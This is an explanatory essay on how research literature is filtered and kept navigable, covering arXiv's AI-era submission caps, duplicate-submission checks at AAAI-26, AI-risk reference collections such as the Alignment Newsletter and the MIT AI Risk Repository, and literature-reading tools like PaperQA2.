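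Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes two researchers who study scientific misconduct. Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers. Reese Richardson doubted that arXiv could apply it widely enough. By one estimate, authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year, and arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they acted on only one in fifty such papers, for example, someone who posted one every month would avoid a ban for about four years on average.

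Richardson also pointed out that although arXiv was set up to share papers quickly, without judging them as a journal would, having a complete AI paper there can now bring prestige by itself. This gives people a reason to post papers that no journal would take.

Checking submissions has also become harder. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for a closer look has grown even faster than the rejection rate. arXiv has a program that searches for suspect papers, but such tools don't stay useful for long, because AI models improve and authors adapt to what arXiv does.

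### Two submissions a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone in all fields to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators stepped in when someone far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. She calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its tools and decide what to expect of authors who use AI.

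According to The Insider, rejected papers count toward the limit, because moderators have to look at them too, but papers that the author withdraws before publication do not. A paper with several authors counts only toward the uploader's limit. Under an older rule from 2024, nobody may have more than three papers waiting for a decision. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

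These terms give authors a reason to send one complete paper instead of splitting the work into several, which would use up their allowance. A single person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. But groups can easily avoid the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026), who runs the astrophysics blog In the Dark, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Ten people who write everything together can still post 20 papers a month.

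Total submissions rose by 4.4% in October, the cap's first month, but October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Over the previous year, submissions had grown by about 3.5% a month on average, based on the September 2025 figure of 26,646 in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report. Growth may have slowed a little, but a single month is too short to tell.

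The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap is working. According to Dietterich, the small group of authors who send many poor papers takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. If the cap stopped them while everyone else submitted more, the total could rise and the moderators would still be better off. It would help to know how many people submitted more than two papers in September, and how many of those papers the moderators rejected.

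A cap on submissions also restricts careless and productive authors alike. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that they had good reasons for their output. A submission fee would let them continue, and arXiv could use the money to hire more staff. But a fee low enough for a student in a poor country would hardly discourage a paper mill, which could pass the cost on to its customers. A refundable deposit, which authors would lose if moderators rejected the paper, would be cheaper for careful authors, but it would turn every rejection into a dispute about money.

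Another option is to host AI-written papers on a separate site. RMF24 describes a new one called Hexagon for "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that people still have to check and understand. In mathematics, some of these papers solve old problems correctly but explain the solutions badly. A separate site would mean less work for arXiv's moderators, but researchers would have to search one more place before calling a result new. The cap could also add places to search if people whom arXiv turns away post their papers on other servers or personal websites.

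### Near-duplicates at AAAI-26

arXiv's limits do nothing about authors who send the same work to several conferences at once. Most AI conferences and journals forbid this. The organizers of AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, checked how often it happened. They had received 28,000 submissions, compared with 12,000 the year before, and 22,423 were left after they removed those with formal defects.

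Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, describe four kinds of duplicate. In the first, the papers are identical. In the second, the authors have reworded the paper, often renaming the algorithm but reporting the same results. In the third, called "alternative universe", two papers present slightly different solutions to the same problem and test them on the same data, but neither mentions the other. The fourth is salami slicing.

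The organizers compared AAAI-26 submissions with each other and with those to nine other conferences and reviewing systems. First, a program represented each title and abstract as a list of numbers and used these to score the similarity of every pair of papers from 0 to 1. The organizers focused on pairs that shared at least one author. Next, GPT-5 read the full text of the most similar pairs, without the authors' names, and rated their overlap from 0 (none) to 5 (clear plagiarism). Finally, three people read the pairs with the most overlap, and the organizers rejected a paper only if all three agreed. Exact duplicates didn't need this last step.

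| Stage | AAAI-26 and other venues | Within AAAI-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a shared author, after a first filter | 98,846 | 17,170 |
| Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 | 11,475 | 6,061 |
| Pairs that GPT-5 compared in full | 4,412 | 16,770 |
| Pairs that GPT-5 rated 4 or 5 | 241 | 298 |
| AAAI-26 papers rejected as duplicates | 105 | 36 |

The 141 rejected papers make up 0.6% of those under review. More than a third of them had also been submitted to NeurIPS, another large AI conference, whose staff had already found 46 exact duplicates by comparing titles and abstracts.

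The thousands of pairs with a similarity of 0.9 are not all duplicates. People who write several papers on one subject naturally produce similar abstracts, and the scores were scaled separately for each venue, so 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. GPT-5 wasn't always right either. Among the pairs that it rated 5 and people then checked, the organizers rejected papers in 39 of 49 across venues, but only 12 of 21 within AAAI-26. When they ran it 16 times on the same 37 pairs, it usually repeated its rating but sometimes gave one that was a step higher or lower.

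Wagstaff and colleagues think the true number of duplicates is probably in the thousands, but their ratings alone don't support such a high figure. GPT-5 gave a 4 or 5 to 539 pairs. If it had also done so for 5.5% of the roughly 7,000 similar pairs it never rated, matching its usual rate across venues, the total would be about 930, including some false alarms. The estimate therefore depends on GPT-5 having missed a great many duplicates. It did miss some, since the organizers rejected several papers from pairs it had rated only 2, but nobody knows how many.

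Submitting two versions of a paper to different reviewers raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If each version has a 20% chance and the reviewers decide independently, that chance is 36%. A language model can reword a paper in seconds. Some authors said they were confused or surprised to have broken the rules, but they must have known about their other paper. The repetition was therefore deliberate, unlike most cases of overlooked medical trials or rediscovered solutions to Erdős problems.

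One of the comparisons comes closer to measuring unknowing repetition. The organizers also had GPT-5 read 18,250 of the most similar AAAI-26 pairs with no author in common. It gave 41 of them (0.2%) a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 1.8% of the pairs with a shared author. The low rate may not mean that strangers rarely do the same work, because the organizers had asked GPT-5 to look for attempts to cheat, and the top rating was for copied text, methods or results. Two teams that independently solved the same problem and described it in their own words would probably have received a low rating.

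Checking also came too late to save reviewers much work. Of the 545 AAAI-26 papers in highly rated pairs, 318 had already been withdrawn or rejected in the normal course of review by the time the organizers could send warnings. Wagstaff and colleagues recommend running the checks as soon as submissions close and agreeing in advance with other conferences on how to share papers confidentially. They also propose a competition in which some teams use AI to disguise published papers as new ones and others try to detect them.

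Duplicates that get through can mislead anyone who later surveys the field, and a meta-analysis that includes two versions of one experiment counts the same data twice. Warning signs include shared authors and results that agree to the last decimal place, and GPT-5 found such matches in some of the pairs. The "alternative universe" papers are harder to spot because their results differ. Each may claim to have the best method, and a reader who finds only one can't tell that its authors also tested another method.

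## Shared reference collections on AI risk

A *shared reference collection* is a wiki, bibliography or database that a research community uses to learn what is already known. Its maintainers can update it whenever they find a mistake or a new paper, whereas authors rarely revise a published survey. Luke Muehlhauser proposed one for AI risk in May 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

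According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, a newcomer who wanted the best available picture of AI risk had to read several books, hundreds of articles and blog posts, and the archives of several forums and a mailing list. The newcomer then had to work out the missing steps in the arguments and spend dozens of hours talking with the leading experts. These conversations were necessary because most of the research existed only in the experts' heads and private documents.

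He also thought journal articles suited the subject badly. Even a 65-page article couldn't answer every objection, and different readers have different objections. In a wiki, someone who already expects very intelligent machines soon could go straight to the page on why confining them might fail.

Muehlhauser modeled the wiki on Scholarpedia, an online encyclopedia written by invited experts. Only selected authors could write for it, and the institute's researchers would edit it. Articles would not go through formal peer review, but their authors would keep revising them as experts commented. He listed about 110 example articles, most of which would contain research that nobody had published, even in a blog post.

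He estimated $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, and $30,000 for the website. The total was $462,000, or about $4,200 per article. He described the staff time as 1,920 hours, or 80 hours a week for two years, but a commenter noticed that 1,920 hours over two years is only 80 a month. At the same $25 an hour, 80 hours a week would have cost $208,000 and raised the total to $622,000. The budget covered only two years and included nothing for keeping the articles up to date.

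### The objections and a smaller wiki

One commenter wrote that the internet is "littered with abandoned wikis" and asked why anyone would spend an hour revising this one after the first burst of effort. Muehlhauser proposed paying people. He expected little from volunteers, since far fewer than 20% of those who offered to help the institute turned out to be useful.

A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said the private wiki he already ran there had not been a great success. He doubted that enough people had the time to sustain a public one, and would have preferred a dozen well-kept pages with links to more advanced material. Muehlhauser thought the Oxford wiki had failed for lack of money but, when asked, said he was not 100% confident that money would produce lasting activity.

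Commenters also disagreed about the cost. One thought $30,000 was far too much for a site that could run on free software. A second replied that people underestimate the work of running an active website. The maintainer of the existing LessWrong wiki reported spending 5–15 minutes a day on spam and on users the spam filter had wrongly blocked, which is about 30 to 90 hours a year, not counting any work on the articles. Another commenter thought the project was premature because nobody could yet write code that would produce any of the failures the wiki would describe.

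Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, suggested three other uses for the money. The institute could write up its unpublished ideas as concisely as possible, gradually improve the LessWrong wiki, and try to interest academics outside the two institutes in AI risk. He had noticed that Muehlhauser's series of posts tended to cover the basics and stop before reaching anything new. Muehlhauser replied that all three projects were under way. One of the papers he mentioned was evidently Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

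The institute chose the cheaper wiki, and in November 2012 it announced a set of new and greatly expanded LessWrong wiki articles in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012), thanking eleven contributors. A reader then listed twelve more articles he wanted. Volunteers wrote eight of them, and one person wrote seven of those. Another reader asked whether anyone was watching the new pages in case later style edits made them less accurate.

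The announcement described all this as preparation for the larger wiki, which the institute never built. Years later, a commenter who had found the old proposal asked why. The commenter wrote that research on AI risk was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate, and that the LessWrong wiki was apparently dead.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The most widely read collection of the following years, the Alignment Newsletter, grew out of the notes of Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student. When someone at a Berkeley seminar suggested that the members take turns finding new papers for each other, Shah, who already did this for himself, offered to do it for everyone. He made his weekly summaries public in April 2018.

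Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, asked readers to think of him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who also emails out a weekly list of changes. Most entries had a summary and an opinion. He considered the opinions the key feature, because authors tend to exaggerate the importance of their own work and a researcher who wasn't involved can correct for that.

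Each issue took 15–20 hours, including a few from two other writers. Shah spent 700–800 hours in the first year, roughly half of which he would have spent reading anyway. At the $25 hourly rate in Muehlhauser's budget, Shah's time would have cost $17,500 to $20,000.

By then the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Shah expected the literature to keep growing and wrote, "I won't be able to keep up." He planned to go on adding links to the spreadsheet but to summarize a smaller share of them. A commenter suggested making the newsletter a full-time job, paid for by a grant or by subscribers. Shah answered that it would then double in length and people wouldn't read most of it. He also thought a full-time researcher like him would do more good by doing more research than by summarizing everyone else's.

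From the start, the spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018 and little on the more mathematical theories of AI agents, which Shah found hard to understand. Someone who used it to check whether an idea was new could easily miss an older paper.

The Alignment Newsletter later became more selective. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers but fewer summaries per issue. His views had become firmer, and he now chose papers partly by how well they fitted those views. He warned that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field. He had also recruited six more writers, for a total of nine besides himself, but more than half had stopped contributing.

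In issue 172, Shah apologized for a long break. The latest episode of the audio version, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is number 173, from July 2022. People evidently still listen to it, because MyPodcastData's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* shows it in Apple's British technology news charts in May 2026.

Shah also considered whether a collection that everyone reads could mislead everyone at once. If most researchers come to believe something because it was in the newsletter, each may take the others' agreement as further evidence. He wasn't very worried, because each issue contained so much that any single idea would probably get lost. He thought the danger was greater for ideas he repeated often, such as his disagreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety.

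Other people tried to make this material easier to search. The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database (TAI means "transformative AI") collected work on AI safety, and an app called AI Safety Papers let readers explore the database together with the newsletter's summaries. The app did not update automatically, so it includes summaries only up to a certain date.

A more ambitious project ended before it had any users. Harrison, in *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, describes a map that would show policy proposals, arguments and research questions as points, with lines joining related ones. Someone studying interpretability rules who needed to understand competition between the US and China could have followed the lines to what others had already found. Harrison thought this might save more than half the time of a literature review. He gave up after one or two months,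 when a fund rejected his grant application. One of his aims had been to reduce the effort that is duplicated when people don't publish their work, so he published a description of the unfinished project. A commenter replied that similar tools had "consumed many years of brilliant lives", usually with marginal results.

### How the AI Risk Repository finds its documents

The closest thing to a maintained collection on AI risk today is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland released in August 2024. Its entries come from published lists and classifications of risks, which the researchers call frameworks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wanted to deal with inconsistent vocabulary. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to preventing a model from leaking personal data from its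 training material or to freedom from government surveillance.

In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a term for risk and a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy". They also followed citations to and from the relevant documents and asked experts what was missing. This gave them 17,288 records.

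Nobody read all of these. Two reviewers first labeled a random sample of 264 records as relevant or irrelevant. A program called ASReview learned from the labels and put the remaining records in order, with the most promising at the top. As the reviewers worked down the list and labeled more records, the program improved its ranking. They could stop once four conditions held:

- They had found every paper on a short list of key papers.
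- They had screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant.
- They had screened more than 10% of the total.
- The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

The last condition is weak evidence by itself. If one record in 100 were relevant, a random run of 50 would contain no relevant ones 61% of the time. The rule depends on the program having already moved the relevant records to the top. But one of the four key papers was still several thousand places down the list when the other three conditions held. Slattery and colleagues blamed a bug and switched to a different ranking method, which put the missing paper among the first two records.

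The reviewers screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. They considered 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of these came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and nine from experts. The database search therefore had a recall of at most 49%. The stopping rules aim for 95%, but only of the records that the search had already retrieved, which exclude any government report that isn't in Scopus or on a preprint server.

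Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single kind of risk or industry because they wanted broad classifications. They also left out documents that discuss other people's lists without proposing a new one. So the Repository contains many statements that AI could help people make biological weapons, but not the laboratory trial that tested whether it does.

### Sorting the risks

Five of the researchers copied the risks word for word into a spreadsheet, with the page number of each. A risk could be a broad category, such as privacy, or a subcategory, such as leaking sensitive information. By the end of 2025 the spreadsheet contained 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

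The team classified the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing classification, tried to sort the risks into its categories, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. They did this twice because some documents focus on how a risk arises and others on what harm it does.

The classification by cause started from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy. Coders answered three questions about each risk.

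| Question | Answers, with share of risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system 42%, people 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before the AI is deployed 13%, afterwards 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The classification by harm started from Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list of risks from language models. It now has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

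| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A system that works less well for some groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading answers |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Relying too much on an AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems |
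| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | An AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's |

Using a chatbot to write computer viruses would come under "people", "yes" and "afterwards" in the first classification and "malicious actors and misuse" in the second. About 13% of the entries fit neither classification, because the original was too vague or did not describe a risk.

One reviewer coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would categorize the risks the same way. Even a 5% error rate would mean about 75 misplaced entries. But each entry includes its quotation and page number, so users can check its classification against the original.

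### What individual lists leave out

On average, a framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. More than three quarters of the 74 documents discuss the safety and failures of AI systems. 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and two documents discuss whether AI systems themselves might deserve protection. Someone who read five of the documents at random would have a 13% chance of reading at least one of those two.

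The averages have changed little since the first version. In *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), a press report from the launch, Slattery said that the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains then in use. The most thorough framework at the time covered less than today's best does. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that it missed about 30% of the risks.

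A gap in a list may be deliberate. A framework for catastrophes has no reason to include rude chatbots, and a report on language models can leave out robots. Still, the average of 8 is a useful warning against treating a single framework as a complete checklist. Slattery and colleagues also hope that seeing what others have covered will stop writers from producing new lists of the same risks.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says in its notice *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) that it worked with the MIT team to compare more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents with the risk categories and several other classifications. An analyst could use the comparison to find risks that appear in many frameworks but in few laws.

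### Why the number of risks is not evidence

The figure of 1,700 AI risks is a count of entries in lists. A newspaper reader may mistake it for the number of ways scientists have found that AI causes harm. If ten documents mention fraud, fraud accounts for at least ten entries, even if none of the documents offers evidence. If one document splits fraud into six kinds, it adds six more.

The version history in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) shows how much depends on the authors' habits.

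| Version | Documents added | Risks added | Risks per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | 22 |

(These rounded additions sum to somewhat more than the current total.) The nine documents added in April 2025 contained longer lists of risks than those added in December 2024, which does not mean that AI became three times as dangerous over those months.

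The entries aren't independent. The collection includes Weidinger's classification and closely related editions of the same list, so some risks appear several times.

Percentages have the same weakness. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported in 2024 that 51% of the risks were due to AI systems and 34% to people. The current figures are 42% and 38%. The shift comes from the choice of documents, and perhaps from changes in coding, so it does not show how often AI systems are at fault.

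Slattery and colleagues say that they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, and that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence outside their review. Their practical advice is less careful. They quote the percentages of risks caused by human decisions and by AI systems, and suggest that regulators address the first group through training requirements and the second through technical standards. A regulator who divided a budget by those percentages would be basing it on how often people list each kind of risk, rather than on how likely or severe the risks are.

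The team does offer separate resources for other questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a page of instructions that directs AI assistants to an expert survey for which risks matter most, a record of reported incidents for observed harms, and another database for possible remedies. It tells them to distinguish the remedies from evidence that they work. For estimating how likely a harm is, the Repository is useful mainly as an index. An analyst can use it to find documents that discuss the harm, but then has to look for evidence in them.

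### Updates that depend on recommendations

A *living review* is one whose authors update it as new studies appear. The Repository is a living review only in a limited sense, because the team has not repeated its April 2024 search. Since then, the team has added only documents recommended by experts, by framework authors or through a public form.

Documents can take a long time to be added. One of the nine added in December 2025 was a discussion paper that the British government had published for its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Four others dated from 2024.

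The team has also been accepting a smaller share of recommendations. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 and accepted 22. Over the rest of 2025 it received 78 and accepted nine, so it had to check almost nine documents for each one it added, up from two.

At the end of 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) set out a plan for an update in every quarter of 2025, but the team released only two that year. It now describes its schedule as twice a year. In June 2026, the main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gave the total as 74 frameworks, the same as in December.

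Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the project. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository depends on continued support from institutions, and promise to announce on the website if it becomes a static archive. Few maintainers make this promise. Readers of Shah's spreadsheet, for example, have to notice from the dates that he has stopped adding to it.

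### An automated wiki

Language models have made it possible to build a wiki like Muehlhauser's with far less labor. Longterm Wiki is meant to help funders and researchers decide where to put more money or time into AI safety. According to its *About This Wiki* page, it has about 550 pages, five times as many as Muehlhauser planned. Its planning documents describe two person-years of work. If that is about 4,000 hours, each page took about seven hours. Muehlhauser's figure of $4,200 per article would pay for 168 hours at $25 an hour.

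Programs help generate the pages, check them and grade them from 0 to 100 on qualities such as rigor and completeness. Editors may not set the grades by hand. More than 20 automatic checks cover problems such as broken references between pages and dollar signs that would not display properly.

Such checks don't catch a false statement that is correctly formatted. LongtermWiki's summary of the AI Risk Repository says the Repository has been "updated quarterly since August 2024", but the intervals between versions were four, four and eight months. The summary also gives the number of frameworks as "65+", which was the total before the December 2025 update.

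Both mistakes probably came from the Repository's own website. The quarterly schedule was the team's plan for 2025. When the team announced the December 2025 update, it reported adding nine frameworks but left the old figure of 65 in a standard paragraph further down. A person who read the whole announcement would notice the conflict, but a program that copies the standard paragraph passes on the old number, and the next program may copy it from the wiki.

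The wiki's developers also studied earlier projects. They concluded that a wiki works better with paid contributors than with volunteers alone, does better as part of an existing website than on its own, and needs a single editor in charge. They recommend a narrow focus, and contrast Stampy, a collection of questions and answers about AI safety, with Arbital, an earlier website that tried to explain a much wider range of subjects.

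### The end of Papers with Code

In 2025, machine-learning researchers saw the risk of a collection having only one owner, in the case of Papers with Code. This free website linked papers to their code and listed the best published scores on many tests, so a researcher with a new method could look up the score to beat. Coursera's *Papers With Code* reports that the site had more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 of these rankings and 1,000 tasks at the time of a post by one of its founders.

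Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* dates the closure to July 24–25 and says that the rankings and the interface that let other programs fetch the data are no longer maintained. Codesota hopes to replace the site, so it has an interest in making the loss look serious, but Coursera confirms the closure. The old address now leads to a page of currently popular papers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

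The data survived because the site's license let anyone copy them. But an archive of best scores goes out of date faster than most collections, because a record can be beaten the next day, while a paper's description of its own experiment stays true. Someone who consults the 2025 copy may believe that a method still holds a record that others have since beaten many times, and wrongly claim a new one.

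A Hugging Face employee who signs as Niels has begun to rebuild the service. He uses AI agents to read papers and compile the rankings, and checks the results himself. So far he has included only prominent papers whose results he already knows to be the best. With the agents, collecting results takes little work, but the site can't grow faster than he can check them.

### Who pays for upkeep

The collections differ in who selects the material and in how far a user can check it.

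| Collection | Size | Who selects or checks | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong wiki expansion | Not stated | Institute staff and volunteers | Apparently inactive |
| Alignment Newsletter | 173 issues | Rohin Shah, with up to nine other writers | July 2022 |
| Papers with Code | Over 18,000 papers | Website owned by Meta | Closed July 2025 |
| AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks from 74 documents | Research team at two universities | December 2025 |
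| LongtermWiki | About 550 pages | Programs and an editor | 2026 |

Muehlhauser's budget can show why upkeep is the hard part. If keeping an article accurate cost a tenth of its original price each year, the finished wiki would need about $46,000 a year, and after ten years the upkeep would have cost as much as the writing. The annual cost would grow if new research required new articles.

The wiki would be worth its cost only if enough researchers used it. If it saved each researcher 100 hours, worth $2,500 at his rate, it would need 185 users to recover the initial $462,000. In 2019 Shah guessed that only 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers in AI safety might subscribe to his newsletter, and there were surely fewer in 2012. Based on saved time alone, the institute was probably right not to build the wiki. Covering the upkeep would take only about 19 new users a year, which a growing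 field can easily supply.

Shared collections save readers time, but the maintainer has to spend time on them. A researcher who spends 15 hours a week on summaries writes fewer papers, even though the summaries help other researchers write more. Grants can compensate the maintainer, but funders prefer new projects to corrections of last year's entries. Volunteers help most while a project is new, as happened with both the LessWrong wiki and the newsletter.

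The developers of LongtermWiki advise having a single editor to keep standards consistent, but the collection then stops when the editor does. Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems also depends heavily on one person. An open license reduces this danger because others can copy the material and continue the work, though someone must still be willing to do the checking. The files from Papers with Code, for example, made a successor possible.

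Maintainers can also promise less by updating only the most-used pages, showing the date of the last check on every entry, and stating which years and languages the search covered. A reader who finds nothing on a question would then know whether anyone had searched for work on it.

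## Programs that read the literature

People who maintain shared collections run out of time to read, and programs can now do some of that reading. Researchers were searching published papers for overlooked knowledge long before language models existed.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called *undiscovered public knowledge*. Two published findings can together imply a third that nobody has noticed because the people who read about one don't read about the other.

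Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another that people with Raynaud's disease often have unusually viscous blood. King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that no publication directly connected fish oil with the disease. Swanson made the connection and suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the disease, but not in those whose symptoms came from another illness.

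This method became known as *literature-based discovery*. It looks for cases where A affects B and B affects C, but no paper discusses A and C together. Such a chain is only a hypothesis. B might be a symptom of C, in which case changing B would not help. There are also far too many chains. If papers on fish oil mention 100 effects, and each effect appears in papers on 100 diseases, up to 10,000 pairs need sorting. Swanson later developed Arrowsmith, a program that helps users find the terms two sets of papers share.

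### From a question to a cited answer

A language model that can't search answers from what it absorbed in training. It may support the answer with *fabricated references*, citations to works that don't exist. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program first finds relevant texts and then gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe an early system of this kind, PaperQA2, which they built at the research nonprofit FutureHouse. It answers a question in four steps:

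1. A language model turns the question into keywords, searches for papers with them, and splits the papers it finds into passages.
2. The program represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and keeps the 30 passages most similar to the question. A language model then summarizes what each passage contributes to the answer and scores its relevance.
3. A model writes an answer with citations from the best 5 to 15 summaries.
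4. If the evidence looks thin, the model can search again with other keywords, or follow citations to and from the papers it already has. It can also report that it has too little information.

The second step can match a passage to a question even if they use different words. But the first step is a keyword search, so it misses a psychology paper if the model doesn't search for the terms the paper uses. Following citations can find the missing paper only if it cites, or is cited by, a paper already found.

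Skarlinski and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. A version that always ran the same steps once and could not go back was less accurate. Accuracy also fell when they removed the summaries, and it was lower still when weaker models such as GPT-3.5 wrote them. The full system used an average of 14.5 papers per question, and each answer cost $1 to $3.

Newer systems work in much the same way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes commercial "deep research" agents as running a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

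### PaperQA2 against experts

To test the system, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer appeared in the main text of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Nine people who had a doctorate or were studying for one answered some of the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did. The averages imply roughly these results per 100 questions.

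| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Experts | 68 | 24 | 8 |

The word "superhuman" in the paper's title refers partly to precision, the share of given answers that were correct, which was 85.2% for PaperQA2 and 73.8% for the experts. The program gave no more correct answers than the experts did, but it gave half as many wrong ones because it more often reported that it had too little information. This is useful to people who prefer no answer to a wrong one.

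However, the answer to each question was in a single paper. A risk analyst usually needs all the important evidence on a question, and a program that is good at finding one fact can still miss most of the relevant literature.

Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts checked statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. The cited source did not support 13.5% of the program's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Even a program that cites only real papers can make this error, and checking that the reference exists won't reveal it.

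### Contradictions between papers

Skarlinski and colleagues then used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions. A language model extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 randomly chosen biology papers. PaperQA2 searched for evidence against each claim and rated the result on an 11-point scale, counting 8 or more as a contradiction. It flagged 6.85% of 3,180 claims, or 2.34 per paper. In one case, a 2010 study found that colorectal cancer patients with more of the protein LEF1 survived longer, but a 2011 study found the opposite.

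Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with the program on 70. At that rate, they would confirm an average of 1.64 contradictions per paper across all the flagged claims, which Skarlinski and colleagues call a lower bound.

The researchers suspected that the program's explanations had swayed the experts, so they ran a second test in which experts saw the same passages without the explanations. The experts then agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims but with the program on only 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

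Another of their tests casts doubt on the 70%. They turned the multiple-choice questions into true and false statements, and the program wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. At that rate, 3,180 true claims would produce about 220 false alarms, as many as it flagged in total. Either false alarms are rarer with real claims, or the experts were too generous. The published figures imply that the program caught only about half of the false statements.

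A contradicted paper was not necessarily wrong when it appeared. A 1985 paper stated that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, and later research found it in other parts of the cell too. An analyst who relies on the older paper would still want to know this. For $20 to $60, the program could check the twenty claims that an estimate depends on, and the analyst could then read the sources behind each warning. If the program gave no warning about a claim, that would be only weak evidence that no paper contradicts it.

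The same applies to questions about whether anyone has done something before. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 42 statements that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied, and the program correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them. But a program that always reported a lack of evidence would have scored 100%. It is harder to recognize that an earlier study exists when it uses unfamiliar terms.

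### Reading a whole field in advance

PaperQA2 goes back to the papers for each question. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead extracted the findings of a field once and stored them. For their atlas of human–AI interaction, they searched an open index of research for titles and abstracts that mentioned both people and AI. The search returned 243,378 works, of which a language model classified 40,148 as relevant and empirical. They obtained the full text of 32,470 of those and extracted the atlas's 308,802 claims from 31,741.

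The model first lists a paper's findings in nearly the original words, with the section each came from. It then puts each finding into a standard form. The finding may be that one thing increases, decreases or has no effect on another, that two conditions differ, or that something has a certain value, such as an average trust rating. The model also records the AI system and the people studied for each claim. A later step merges different names for the same thing, such as "college student" and "tertiary student".

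With claims in this form, a reader can look up everything that reportedly affects people's trust in chatbots and see where the studies disagree. A program could also search the claims for chains like Swanson's. But the atlas includes only open-access papers, and 19% of those that passed the screening are missing because their full text was unavailable. Its search terms also favor recent work. The atlas would leave out a study of whether pilots trust an autopilot unless the study's title or abstract used a term such as "AI" or "machine learning", although the study may be what someone researching overreliance on AI needs.

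Users also cannot assume that every extracted claim is correct. If the model misread only 2% of them, the atlas would contain about 6,000 false claims. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the atlas with ten researchers and students. That is enough people to reveal problems with the interface, but too few to show that users overlook fewer earlier findings.

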